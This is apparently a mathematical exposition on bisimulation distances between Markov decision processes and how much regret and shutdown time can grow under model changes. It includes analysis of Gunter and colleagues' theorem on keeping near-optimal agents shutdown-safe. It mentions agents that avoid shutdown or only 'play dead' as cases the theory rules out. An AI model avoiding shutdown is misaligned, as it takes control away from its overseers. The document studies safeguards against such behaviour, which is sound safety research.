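Song and colleagues did not prove that d_H has the properties of a distance. Gunter and colleagues tried to prove that it is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and is zero between any MDP and itself, but may also be zero between two different MDPs. The claim is true, but one step in their proof is wrong. For a state s of M₁ and a state t of M₂, they claim that the smallest value of d′(s, u) + d′(u, t) over the states u of a third MDP is at most the smallest d′(s, u) plus the smallest d′(u, t). This can fail because different states u may attain the two minima. For example, if the third MDP has two states, one at distance 0 from s and 1 from t and the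 other at distance 1 from s and 0 from t, both sums are 1 but the minima add up to 0.

The usual argument for Hausdorff distances repairs the proof. For any state s of M₁, let u be its nearest state in M₃, and let t be the nearest state to u in M₂. The distance from s to u is at most d_H(M₁, M₃), and the distance from u to t is at most d_H(M₃, M₂). By the triangle inequality for states, the distance from s to t is therefore at most d_H(M₁, M₃) + d_H(M₃, M₂). The same argument starting from M₂ completes the proof.

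### The worst state or the average state

The other measure in Song and colleagues' paper, which they call the Kantorovich distance between the MDPs, uses transport a second time. One unit of weight is spread evenly over the states of each MDP, and the distance is the smallest average d′ over which one set of weights can be moved onto the other. They introduced it because one unusual state alone can determine d_H.

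Their example compares two small mazes. In one, an agent can get from the start to the goal through either of two cells, R1 and R2. In the other, an obstacle blocks the cell that corresponds to R1. By their figures, R1 is at distance 20 from every state of the second maze, while the start, R2 and the goal have counterparts at distances 10, 5 and 0. The Hausdorff distance, d_H, is the largest of these, 20. The Kantorovich distance is their average, (20 + 10 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 8.75, which gives every state equal weight. If the goal is absorbing and a blocked move leaves the agent in place, some of the published distances are higher than the formula gives. Recomputing them on those assumptions with c_T = 0.5 gives a d_H of 10, which R1 still determines.

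Song and colleagues tested both measures on randomly generated ten-by-ten mazes. The agent could move in four directions, stayed in place if it hit an obstacle or an edge, and received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. They used what an agent had learned in a source maze to set the starting values for a target maze, then measured how fast the agent learned the target maze. One transfer method gave each target state the value of its nearest source state, and another averaged source values according to the transport plan.

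The first set of experiments varied the distance between the source and target MDPs. As the Kantorovich distance rose from near 0 to about 25, value iteration (repeated application of the Bellman equation) needed more rounds, and a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, earned less reward over its first 50 episodes. The Hausdorff distance showed no such relation. The paper suggests that outliers may be the reason.

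In the second set, they ranked 100 source mazes by their distance from one target. Value iteration took 20 rounds without transfer. With transfer, it took one round from the nearest source and 11 from the second-nearest, whichever measure they used for the ranking. It took 14 or 15 rounds from the third and fourth. So even the Hausdorff distance identified useful sources, though they note that it can miss some of the most similar mazes.

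These experiments provide little evidence of how well d_H works as a guarantee. Each set used a single random target maze, and the learning agent had a discount factor of γ = 0.9 while the distance used c_T = 0.5. A difference ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight for the agent but only 0.1% in the distance, and because γ is larger than c_T, the value bound does not apply. Tao and colleagues later tested Song and colleagues' measure on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, and found that a transferred policy could lose more value than the measure indicated, though Song and colleagues had not claimed that it was an upper bound.

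An average over states is also a poor choice when the question is whether an agent shuts down. If an MDP with 1,000 states gains one new state in which the agent can avoid shutdown, and nothing else changes, the Kantorovich distance is at most about 0.001 out of a maximum of 1, however unusual the new state is. The distance also depends on how many copies of a state the modeller lists. In the change from one queue to two, pending states hold half the weight in the old MDP and two-thirds in the new one. One-sixth of the weight must therefore move between "off" and "pending", which are 0.1 apart, so the Kantorovich distance is 0.017, compared with 0.0024 for the slip. The harmless relabelling thus counts as a change seven times as large as the slip, whereas d_H assigns the relabelling a distance of zero. Gunter and colleagues use d_H in their theorem.

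MDPs can also be compared without bisimulation. Song and colleagues describe one group of measures based on how much transfer helps. These are hard to compute before the agent has learned the target task. A second group compares only rewards or only transitions, and requires both MDPs to have the same states and actions. Konidaris and co-workers compare the features that describe the agent, but someone has to identify those features first. In *Measuring Structural Similarities in Finite MDPs*, Wang, Dong and Shao treat an MDP as a graph and define state similarity and action similarity in terms of each other, but within a single MDP. According to Tao and colleagues, Visús, García and Fernández singled out the cross-model bisimulation distance as effective in their survey, but stressed that existing measures had few theoretical guarantees.

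### A bound from the tables alone

When two MDPs have the same states and actions, Tao and colleagues bound d′ by the differences between their tables. With the usual weights, their result says that for every state s

d′(s, s) ≤ max over states and actions of [ |R₁ − R₂| + (γ · R̄ / (1 − γ)) · TV ]

Here |R₁ − R₂| is the difference in reward for the same state and action, TV is the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, and R̄ is the largest difference in reward, for any action, between a state of one MDP and a state of the other. Each state can be matched with the same state in the other MDP, so the right-hand side is also an upper bound on d_H.

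The proof uses a simple transport plan that may be far from optimal. The plan leaves the probability that the two distributions share in place and moves only the rest, an amount equal to TV. The shared part contributes at most the largest distance between namesakes. The rest contributes at most R̄ per unit of probability, because no distance exceeds R̄. Substituting these estimates into the definition of d′ gives an inequality with the largest distance between namesakes on both sides, and solving for that distance gives the bound.

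For the slip, the rewards don't change, TV is 0.05 and R̄ is 1. The bound on the distance is therefore 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and the bound on the change in optimal value is ten times that, or 4.5. The true change in optimal value is 0.047, almost a hundred times smaller than its bound.

Reinforcement learning theory has an older result of the same form, known as the simulation lemma. It limits how much the value of any fixed policy can change when the rewards and transition probabilities change. Let g be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's values in the two MDPs. In any one state, the difference in value has three parts:

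- the difference in immediate reward;
- the effect of the changed probabilities, which is at most γ · TV times the gap between the highest and lowest values in one of the MDPs;
- the difference in value that remains at the next state, which is at most γ · g.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two values differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). Adding the three parts and solving for g gives

g ≤ max over states and actions of [ |R₁ − R₂| + (γ / (1 − γ)) · TV ] / (1 − γ)

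When R̄ = 1, this is the same as the value bound that follows from Tao and colleagues' result, so it is also 4.5 for the slip. Unlike the value bound from d′, which covers only optimal values, the lemma covers every policy, but it requires the states to be matched in advance.

Two worst-case assumptions account for the excess. The first is that the misdirected probability could reach a state worth 10 more or less than the intended one. A′ is worth only 1.047 more than T′, so this makes the bound 9.55 times too large. The second is that the same error could recur at every step forever. The agent soon reaches "off", where nothing has changed, so this inflates the bound by a further factor of 10.

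In some MDPs both assumptions are nearly correct. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a change gives each step a 5% chance of dropping it into a state where it earns nothing from then on. Its value falls from 10 to 6.9. The bound is again 4.5, but the true loss is now 3.1. From the table alone, this change looks the same as the slip, since both alter one row by 0.05 and leave the rewards as they were. The distance d′ differs between them because it depends on where the misdirected probability goes, and the value bound it gives is exact in both cases.

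### The scale of the rewards

Saying that two MDPs are within 0.005 of each other means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. If we multiply all rewards in both versions of the example by 0.01, the agent has no reason to behave differently, but the distance for the slip falls from 0.0047 to 0.000047. The value bound still holds because the values shrink by the same factor, but ε must shrink too. With the new rewards, the best possible value from A is 0.01, so at ε = 0.1 even an agent that never works counts as ε-optimal. Gunter and colleagues note that changing c_R has the same effect on the distance as rescaling both sets of rewards, so c_R could be any positive number.

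The distance can be misleading if the rewards in only one of the two MDPs are rescaled. Suppose the deployment model is the original example with rewards multiplied by 0.01. The same policies are optimal, but d_H is 0.099, about 21 times the distance for the slip. States also get the wrong counterparts. "Pending" in the new MDP is 0.099 from "pending" in the old one but only 0.001 from "off", because a state with almost no reward closely resembles one with none. Adding a constant to every reward in one MDP causes a similar problem. An extra 0.1 at every step leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but makes d_H equal to 0.1.

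Gunter and colleagues suggest choosing the relative scale of the two reward functions to minimise d_H. They multiply one set of rewards by h and the other by 1 − h, and search for the best h between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the comparison is not meaningful if the best h is 0 or 1, because one of the reward functions is then multiplied by zero. In this example, any h close to 0 is also a risk, because it shrinks the old rewards until they are as small as the new ones, which makes all distances small whether or not the two MDPs are alike.

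### The names of the actions

The cross-model distance compares "work" only with "work" and "wait" only with "wait". Suppose the deployment model swaps the two names, so that "wait" gives a reward of 1 and switches the agent off, while "work" gives no reward and leaves the task pending. The two MDPs still offer the same choices. For either name, the rewards in the two pending states differ by 1 and the next states are 0.1 apart, so the distance between the pending states is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Each pending state is only 0.1 from the other MDP's "off" state, so d_H = 0.1. This renaming therefore gives a distance about 21 times as large as the slip does, even though the slip changes what the actions do and not just their names.

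Lax bisimulation removes this dependence on action names, both within a single MDP and between two. For a single MDP, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden proved in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* that it bounds differences in optimal value more tightly than d does. Tao and colleagues extend it to two MDPs and make it their main definition in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*. For each action available in one state, it finds the most similar action in the other state, whatever its name, by comparing rewards and next states. The distance between the states is the largest of these smallest differences, taken in both directions, which is the Hausdorff construction again, applied to actions. It also works when the two MDPs have different numbers of actions. In the example, it matches the old "work" with the new "wait", and the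 distance falls to zero.

The old policy may be unsafe to reuse unchanged even when the lax bisimulation distance is zero. An agent that kept choosing the action named "work" would now stay in the pending state forever. Carrying its behaviour over requires translating its actions as well as its states.

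## From close values to near-optimal policies

Two close MDPs have nearly the same optimal values, but their optimal policies can be completely different. Still, a policy that is near-optimal in one MDP can also be near-optimal in the other. How much reward it loses there depends on how we transfer it.

### The optimal action can flip

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, "left" and "right", and then collects no further reward. "Left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 1 + η, where η is small and can be positive or negative. The only optimal policy is to go right if η = 0.001 and left if η = −0.001. With γ = 0.9, the distance d′ between the two versions of the starting state is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, and it tends to zero as η does. But the two optimal policies still never choose the same action. If "left" led to shutdown and "right" did not, an arbitrarily small change in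 reward would determine whether the optimal agent shut down.

The regret changes much less. An agent that keeps going right after η has changed from 0.001 to −0.001 earns 0.999 when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 0.001. As η tends to zero, so does the regret. The optimal policy jumps because the two actions are tied at η = 0, and near a tie both actions earn almost the same.

One way to remove the jump is to change what the agent optimises. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine the policies of language models, discusses doing this with entropy regularisation. At each step the agent receives a bonus α · H on top of its reward, where α is a positive number called the temperature and H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The regularised problem has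 a single optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the value, bonuses included, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Actions of equal value get equal probability, so ties no longer produce multiple optimal policies.

*The Policy Cliff* proves that this policy is Lipschitz continuous in the rewards, meaning that its action probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in reward. To find such a multiple, suppose no reward changes by more than r and the transitions stay the same. Then no Q-value changes by more than r/(1 − γ), and the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities is at most r/(2α(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 50r at α = 0.1 but 50,000r at α = 0.0001. In the left-or-right example, the probability of going right falls from 0.5025 to 0.4975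 at α = 0.1, but from 0.99995 to 0.00005 at α = 0.0001, which is almost the original jump.

A higher temperature reduces the reward the agent earns. In the two-state example, suppose the agent also collects the bonus in "off", where it has the same two actions. The regularised optimum works with probability 0.81 at α = 0.1, and its regret in the original rewards is 0.023. At α = 1 the probability falls to 0.54 and the regret rises to 0.077. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) found the same trade-off in simulated control tasks. At higher training temperatures, the policies' most likely actions were more robust to disturbances, but returns fell in undisturbed versions of two tasks, a pendulum and a hopping robot.

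Regularisation also restricts nearly optimal agents. An agent loses at least α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the optimal ones in regularised value, where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the agent loses less than ε from every state, the total variation distance between these two distributions is below √(ε/(2α)). At α = 0.1 this bound is 0.07 for ε = 0.001 but 0.71 for ε = 0.1, which allows very different behaviour. These results apply only to agents that optimise the regularised objective, so for ordinary rewards we have to work with regret.

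### Why the bound on optimal values is not enough

As the two queues showed, a bound on V* does not limit how much a particular policy's value can differ between two states. Castro and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which states x and y are at distance 1/(1 − γ), measured without the weight c_R. If a policy takes action b in x and action a in y, its values in the two states differ by k/(1 − γ), where k is set by the rewards.

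For example, suppose every action in x and y leaves the agent in the same state. Action a gives reward 1 in x and 0 in y, while action b gives reward k in both. The states differ only in the reward for a, so their distance is 1/(1 − γ) for every k. If k is at least 1, they also have the same optimal value, k/(1 − γ), because b is best in both. But the policy that takes b in x and a in y receives reward k at every step from x and 0 from y. Raising k makes the difference between the policy's values at x and y as large as we like without changing the distance.

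The bisimulation metric compares the two states under the same action, but this policy takes different actions in them. Its choice in y has a large regret, k/(1 − γ). Near-optimal policies can't produce such large differences in value. If a policy is ε-optimal, its value in each state is less than ε below the optimum, so with the usual weights, its values in two states x and y of the same MDP differ by less than d(x, y)/(1 − γ) + ε.

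The same problem arises between MDPs. A developer may know that a policy is nearly optimal in one model and that a second model has nearly the same optimal values, but still not know what the policy earns in the second model. The policy might lose a little at every step there, or reach states it never visited in the first. We therefore need a bound on the policy's regret in the second model.

### Copying one action

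To carry a policy π from a source MDP M₁ to a target MDP M₂, we need a mapping f that assigns a source state f(t) to each target state t. The carried policy takes each action in t with the same probability that π takes it in f(t). The natural choice for f(t) is the source state nearest to t.

Castro and Precup gave a bound for policy transfer in 2010. According to Tao and colleagues, the bound covers only the optimal policy of the source MDP and reflects the effect of a single action, but not the long-term effect of following the transferred policy.

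Let Δ be the largest distance d′(f(t), t) over all target states, divided by 1 − γ. By the value bound, V₁*(f(t)) and V₂*(t) differ by at most Δ. The same argument applies to each action separately. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Then Q₁*(f(t), a) and Q₂*(t, a) also differ by at most Δ. If a is the best action in f(t), its value there equals V₁*(f(t)), so

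Q₂*(t, a) ≥ V₁*(f(t)) − Δ ≥ V₂*(t) − 2Δ

An agent that copies the source's best action once and then acts optimally in the target loses at most 2Δ. But an agent that follows the carried policy copies an action at every step, and the losses add up. Suppose "left" and "right" now leave the agent where it is, so it faces the same choice at every step. When η changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the agent loses 0.001 by copying "right" once and 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 + … = 0.01 by copying it forever.

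### A bound for any carried policy

Tao and colleagues bound the total loss, and their bound holds for every source policy, optimal or not. Let ρ₁ be the largest regret of π from any source state, and ρ₂ the largest regret of the carried policy from any target state. Their theorem says that

ρ₂ ≤ 2Δ/(1 − γ) + ρ₁ · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

They leave out c_R, so Δ is the largest distance in their units. With the usual weights and γ = 0.9, the bound is 200 times the largest d′ plus 19 times the source regret.

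The proof splits the regret in t into three parts:

- the difference between the optimal values of t and f(t), which is at most Δ;
- the regret of π in f(t), which is at most ρ₁;
- the difference between what π earns from f(t) and what the carried policy earns from t.

For an arbitrary policy, d′ does not bound differences like the third part. Here, however, it does bound the first step, because the agent chooses its next action with the same probabilities in t as in f(t). For later steps, the proof replaces the policy's values with optimal ones in both MDPs. This changes the difference by at most γρ₁ in the source and γρ₂ in the target, and the remaining difference is at most Δ. Altogether, ρ₂ ≤ 2Δ + (1 + γ)ρ₁ + γρ₂, and solving for ρ₂ gives the theorem. Phillips had proved a similar bound using the disjoint union of the two MDPs.

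We can lower the factor on the source regret by extending the one-step argument. In f(t), following π for one step and then acting optimally loses at most ρ₁, since following π for ever would lose no more than that. In t, each step of the carried policy therefore loses at most 2Δ + ρ₁. Adding up the discounted losses gives

ρ₂ ≤ (2Δ + ρ₁)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the factor on ρ₁ falls from 19 to 10, while the factor on the distance stays the same.

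Both bounds are very loose for the slip, the change in which "work" leaves the agent running with probability 0.05. The old optimal policy always chooses "work", which is still optimal after the slip, so its true regret is zero. The distance is 0.0047 and the bound is 0.94, almost as large as the best possible value of 1.047. For MDPs with the same states, Tao and colleagues also give a version that uses only the differences between the tables, but for the slip this bound is 90. The simulation lemma is better in such cases. If it bounds the change in every policy's value by g, then ρ₂ ≤ ρ₁ + 2g, because the optimal value and the policy's own value each change by at most g. For the slip, g is 4.5, so the bound is 9, which is a tenth of 90 but still useless.

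Tao and colleagues tested their theorem on the same random MDPs they used to test Song and colleagues' measure. Each MDP had 20 states, and each action could lead to half of them. They ran 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9 and computed the true regret of the transferred policy from precise value functions. The bound held in every trial, as expected from the proof.

### Mapping actions as well as states

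In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, from December 2025, the same three researchers extend the theorem to MDPs with different sets of actions. This needs a second mapping, g, from source actions to target actions. When π would take action a in f(t), the carried policy takes g(a) in t. We now measure Δ with the lax distance, which ignores the names of the actions. The new bound is

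ρ₂ ≤ [ Δ + δ + (1 + γ)ρ₁ ] / (1 − γ)

Here δ measures how much the actions matched by g can differ. For each target state t and source action a, we add the difference in reward between taking a in f(t) and taking g(a) in t to γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. The largest of these sums is δ.

If g always picks the most similar action, δ is at most Δ and the bound has the same form as before. According to the paper, keeping the action names usually meets this condition when both MDPs have the same actions. It fails in the earlier example that swaps "work" and "wait", where the lax distance is zero but an agent that keeps choosing "work" has a regret of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ is 1.9 and the bound is 19. The most similar action may also depend on the state. In that case g must take the state as an input too, and the proof still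 holds.

The paper also bounds how much data a developer needs in order to learn a model, solve it and use the solution in the real system. The learned model is the source, and its optimal policy has no regret there, so only the distance term remains. For a regret below ε with probability 1 − α (this α is not the temperature), the paper requires

K ≥ ln(2/α) · γ² · R̄² · n² / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁶)

samples of each action in each state, where n is the number of states and R̄ the largest reward. With two states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 600 million samples. A coin-like probability such as the slip's takes nowhere near that many samples to estimate well, so the number mostly reflects how loose the worst-case bounds are.

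The paper's test on a real wireless network is more encouraging. The agent had to divide upload capacity among a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers used data from the network to build hundreds of candidate simulators. They estimated each simulator's distance from the real network, trained an agent in it and ran that agent on the network. Regret, the throughput lost compared with the best policy, rose roughly linearly with the distance. Total variation distance showed a similar trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly. This supports using the paper's distance to choose a simulator before training. It doesn't show that the theorem's constants are realistic, because regret could rise linearly with the distance and still be far below the bound.

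### Whether the factor 1/(1 − γ) is necessary

In the December paper, the researchers transferred each source MDP's optimal policy to a target MDP, using a new set of random MDPs with γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The regret never exceeded 2Δ, which is the bound without its factor 1/(1 − γ). They present this smaller bound as an observation that still needs a proof, and suggest that it could guide practical applications.

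The smaller bound is false in general, as an MDP with two states, s and x, and an "end" state with no rewards shows. The agent can "move", which pays nothing, or "cash in", which ends the run. The source and target differ only in state s:

| State and action | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| s, move | leads to x | stays in s |
| s, cash in | pays 0.89 | pays 0.94 |
| x, move | stays in x | stays in x |
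| x, cash in | pays 1 | pays 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the best plan from s in the source is to move to x and cash in there, which is worth 0.9, compared with 0.89 for cashing in at once. In the target, an agent following the carried policy moves, ends up in s again, and keeps moving forever. It earns nothing, whereas cashing in at once would have earned 0.94.

The MDPs are nevertheless close. "Cash in" differs by 0.05 between the two versions of s. "Move" leads to x in the source and back to s in the target. These states are 0.06 apart without c_R, so "move" contributes 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. Hence Δ = 0.054, and the proposed bound 2Δ is 0.108, far below the true regret of 0.94, while the proved bound is 1.08. For a policy carried by a state mapping, then, nearly the full factor 1/(1 − γ) can be necessary. This was unlikely to show up in the random MDPs, because each action could lead to ten different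 states and an agent would rarely repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The carried policy fails because its actions do not depend on earlier transitions. An agent with memory can avoid this by tracking an imagined source state alongside the real target state. At each step it takes an action that π would take in the imagined state. It then observes the next real state and draws the next imagined state from the transport plan between the two next-state distributions, conditional on that real state. The imagined states then have the same distribution as in a real run of π in the source. The expected discounted difference in reward between the two runs is at most the distance between their starting states, without c_R. If the agent starts with f(t) as its imagined state, its regret from t is therefore at most 2Δ + ρ₁.

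In the example, the imagined state after "move" is x, so the agent cashes in on its second step, even though it is really still in s. It earns 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846, and its regret of 0.094 is within 2Δ. So the bound observed in the December paper does hold for optimal source policies if the agent keeps this memory.

### From ε/2-optimal to ε-optimal

In the argument about shutdown, the source is the changed MDP and the target is the original, which the developer has studied. We want to know how close the two must be for every ε/2-optimal policy of the changed MDP to be ε-optimal in the original.

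Putting ρ₁ = ε/2 into Tao and colleagues' theorem and requiring the result to be at most ε gives

Δ ≤ ε(1 − 3γ)/4

With the usual weights, the largest d′ must therefore be at most (1 − γ)(1 − 3γ)ε/4. At γ = 0.1, this is about 0.16ε. When γ ≥ 1/3, no positive distance satisfies the condition. At γ = 0.9, the source regret alone contributes 9.5ε, which is far too much. The sharper factor on ρ₁ changes the condition to Δ ≤ ε(1 − 2γ)/4, which still requires γ < 1/2.

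No better proof can remove this limit. Suppose the changed MDP is the one with two queues, and a policy waits in A1 and works in A2. With γ = 0.9, its regret is 0.1 from A1 and zero from A2. The original MDP has a single pending state, A, which is at distance zero from both queues. If f maps A to A1, the carried policy waits for ever and its regret is 1, exactly the ten-fold increase that the sharper bound allows. For ε = 0.21, the policy is therefore ε/2-optimal in the changed MDP, but its regret in the original is far above ε, although the distance between the MDPs is zero. Mapping A to A2 would have avoided the problem, but A1 and A2 are equally close to A, so the distance can't be used to choose between them.

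A developer can avoid this by setting a stricter limit than ε/2 on the policy's regret in the changed MDP. If the regret is below (1 − γ)ε/2 and d′ is at most (1 − γ)²ε/4, the sharper bound guarantees that the carried policy is ε-optimal. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the regret must be below 0.005 and the distance at most 0.00025, about a nineteenth of the distance for the slip.

If the two MDPs have the same states and the policy needs no translation, the simulation lemma gives another condition, g ≤ ε/4, under which an ε/2-optimal policy is enough. When only transition probabilities change and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a total variation distance of at most (1 − γ)²ε/(4γ) is sufficient. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this limit is about 0.00056, well below the slip's total variation distance of 0.05.

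The agent with memory needs only Δ ≤ ε/4, or d′ ≤ (1 − γ)ε/4. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 the limit is 0.005, and the slip is within it. When we take a policy for the MDP with the slip and run it in the original MDP, the imagined state can differ from the real one only after the real agent has switched off, so the memory never affects a reward. The same guarantee therefore holds for the ordinary policy without memory, so every stationary policy that is 0.1-optimal after the slip is 0.2-optimal in the original. Direct calculation shows that the regret of any such policy in the original is below 0.092.

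The memory can do harm in the other direction. Suppose the source is the original MDP, and its policy works in A and waits in T, where the choice makes no difference. After the slip, the agent works, and with probability 0.05 it is still running while its imagined state is "off". It then follows the policy for T and waits forever. Its expected loss at the start is only 0.047, well within the bound, but its loss from that later situation is 1.047. The bound of 2Δ + ρ₁ applies to the pair of states in which the agent starts, so it does not guarantee that the policy is near-optimal from every combination of state and memory the agent may reach.

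## From near-optimal policies to the time until shutdown

Once a developer has checked that every near-optimal agent shuts down in the test MDP, we can define N as the largest average number of steps that any of these agents takes to shut down. Gunter and colleagues' main theorem extends this bound to a slightly different MDP. Their proof works when each state of the new MDP matches exactly one state of the old one, and we can then calculate how small the difference between the MDPs has to be. The proof has gaps when several new states match the same old state.

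### What the theorem states

Let M be the MDP that the developer studied and M′ a changed version with the same actions and discount factor. Theorem 5.7 in Gunter and colleagues' paper states that if M is (N, ε)-safe, then there is a number δ between 0 and 1, depending on M, such that M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe whenever d_H(M, M′) < δ and every state outside the safe set of M′ is more than √δ away from every state inside it.

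So if every policy with a regret below ε stops within N expected steps in M, every policy with a regret below ε/2 stops within N + 1 expected steps in M′. A remark after the theorem extends this to any number below ε in place of ε/2, and any number above N in place of N + 1, if δ is small enough. The condition on the safe set, called isolation, rules out states where the agent only plays dead, and the theorem is false without it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists but does not give its size.

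A bound of N on the mean time until shutdown also limits how likely an agent is to run for much longer than N steps. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is still running after 2N steps is at most one half. If it is still running, the mean time remaining from its current state is also at most N, so the bound on this chance halves with every further 2N steps. After 20N steps the chance is at most 1 in 1,024. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs* (2020) uses this argument to show that a run lasts more than m steps with probability at most 2e^(−m/4N). The argument requires the mean to be at most N from every state, which the definition of (N, ε)-safe guarantees.

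### Why stopping time needs its own argument

The bound on values does not apply to the stopping time, although using it would be simpler. If the agent received a reward of 1 for each step it started outside the safe set, its total reward would equal its stopping time. But this total is undiscounted, and the bound divides the distance by 1 − γ, which is zero without discounting.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines distances that still make sense at γ = 1, where the usual equation no longer determines a unique distance. In the running example, without the weight c_R, the distance between A and T must satisfy d = max(1, d), which is true of every d ≥ 1. The paper therefore defines the distance through a game. One player picks actions that expose differences in reward between two states, and the other pairs up the next states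 to keep later differences small. The distance is the total difference in reward when both play optimally, which is 1 for A and T.

These distances provably bound differences in optimal total reward if the optimal totals are finite, but the distances can be infinite. With a reward of 1 per running step, the first player can choose "wait" for ever and gain 1 every time, because the agent in A keeps running while the agent in T is off. The distance between A and T is therefore infinite. No near-optimal agent would wait for ever, but the game, like the metric d, allows every action. To reason about stopping times, we therefore have to use the fact that the agent is near-optimal.

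### The steps of the proof

Gunter and colleagues start by merging all bisimilar states of M, which gives a smaller MDP, M₀, at distance zero from M. They claim that the longest expected stopping time of any ε-optimal policy is the same in both. A policy for M₀ is easy to copy to M, since the agent can do in each state what the policy does in that state's class. The agent then moves between classes with the same probabilities in both MDPs, over any number of steps, so its expected stopping time is the same.

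Going from M to M₀ is harder, because a policy for M may take different actions in bisimilar states. The proof changes the policy one class at a time, so that the agent acts in every state of the class as it does in the state from which it takes longest to stop. According to the paper, this cannot shorten the longest run, and the policy remains ε-optimal because the states are bisimilar.

The second step matches the states of M′ to those of M₀. Let m be the smallest distance between two different states of M₀, and choose δ below m/2. Every state of M′ is within δ of some state of M₀, because d_H is below δ. It can't be within δ of two, because those two would then be less than 2δ apart, which is less than m. Each state of M′ therefore has exactly one counterpart in M₀. The proof then defines an intermediate MDP, M₁, which has the states of M′ but the rewards and transition probabilities of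 their counterparts.

The third step shows that M₁ and M′ have similar transition probabilities. Here the proof assumes a one-to-one matching in which any two states that are not counterparts are more than √δ apart. It uses the dual of the transport problem, which assigns a number to each state. For a given state j, the proof assigns √δ to j and its counterpart, and zero to all other states. This is allowed because two states with different numbers are never counterparts and so are more than √δ apart. The average numbers under the two next-state distributions then differ by √δ times the difference between the probabilities of moving to j and to its counterpart. This cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, which is at most δ/c_T because d′ includes c_T times that distance. Dividing by √δ shows that no transition probability changes by more than √δ/c_T. The paper gives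 √δ, without c_T, but the difference does not affect the argument.

Next, the proof applies an ε/2-optimal policy of M′ in the old MDP and assumes that the policy is ε-optimal there if δ is small enough. With a one-to-one matching, this follows from the simulation lemma, since the transition probabilities and rewards are close.

The last step compares the stopping times. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between the states outside the safe set. Each row of P^k gives the probabilities of being in each of these states after k steps without having stopped, so the row's sum is the chance that the agent is still running. Summing these chances over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives the expected stopping time. In the running example, P has a single entry, 1 − p, and the sum is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. The paper notes that a small enough change in the entries of P changes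 the sum by at most 1, which gives the bound of N + 1.

The paper's own sum leaves out the first step because its derivation places each shutdown one step too early. The drop in the chance that the agent is still running, from step k to step k + 1, is the chance that it stops at step k + 1, but the derivation uses it as the chance of stopping at step k. The paper does include the first step elsewhere, when it calculates that an agent with a 1/N chance of shutdown at every step runs for N steps on average.

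### An explicit bound on the extra time

The phrase "small enough" can be replaced by a formula. Take a one-to-one matching and a policy that acts in the same way in both MDPs. Let η be the largest change in any row of the transition matrix, where the change in a row is the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. Let N be the policy's longest expected stopping time in the old MDP and N′ its longest in the new one. If ηN is below 1, then

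N′ ≤ N / (1 − ηN)

To see why, write x(s) for the expected number of steps left from state s in the old MDP, where each step reduces x by 1 on average. In the new MDP, the next state has a slightly different distribution. Since x is always between 0 and N, this difference can raise the expected value of x at the next state by at most ηN, so each step still reduces x by at least 1 − ηN on average. The agent starts with x at most N, so it needs at most N/(1 − ηN) steps on average to bring x to zero.

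The new bound is at most N + 1 if

η ≤ 1 / (N(N + 1))

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) leads to the same formula. It studies agents that incur a cost at every step until they reach a goal. If every step costs 1, the total cost is the number of steps. The paper's version of the simulation lemma then includes the inequality N′ ≤ (1 + ηN′)N, which rearranges to the bound above.

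The lemma also gives a bound in the opposite direction if η times the longest expected time in the known model is at most 2. The 2 looks like a misprint for ½. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it takes 10 steps on average. If a change removes that chance and leaves the agent where it is, one transition probability falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1, so η = 0.2. The product is then exactly 2, which meets the printed condition, but the agent now never reaches the goal.

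We still need to bound η using d_H. Two different states of the old MDP are at least m apart, and each is within d_H of its counterpart. By the triangle inequality, a state is then at least m − d_H away from every state of the other MDP except its counterpart. When a transport plan turns one row into the other, it has to move η/2 of the probability between states that are not counterparts, because half of η is probability leaving some states and the other half is the same probability arriving in others. The plan's cost is therefore at least (m − d_H) · η/2. The cheapest plan costs at most d_H/c_T, so

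η ≤ 2d_H / (c_T(m − d_H))

Using the paper's limit of √δ/c_T on each entry's change would give a much weaker result, because with 100 states outside the safe set, a row could change by 100 times as much. At N = 100 and c_T = 0.9, δ would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹³. The bound that uses m allows a d_H of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ if m = 0.1.

### How much change the running example can tolerate

In the running example, m is the distance between A and T, which is 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the exact value of N is 2.11. The condition for at most one extra step is then η ≤ 0.152, which holds whenever d_H is at most about 0.0064.

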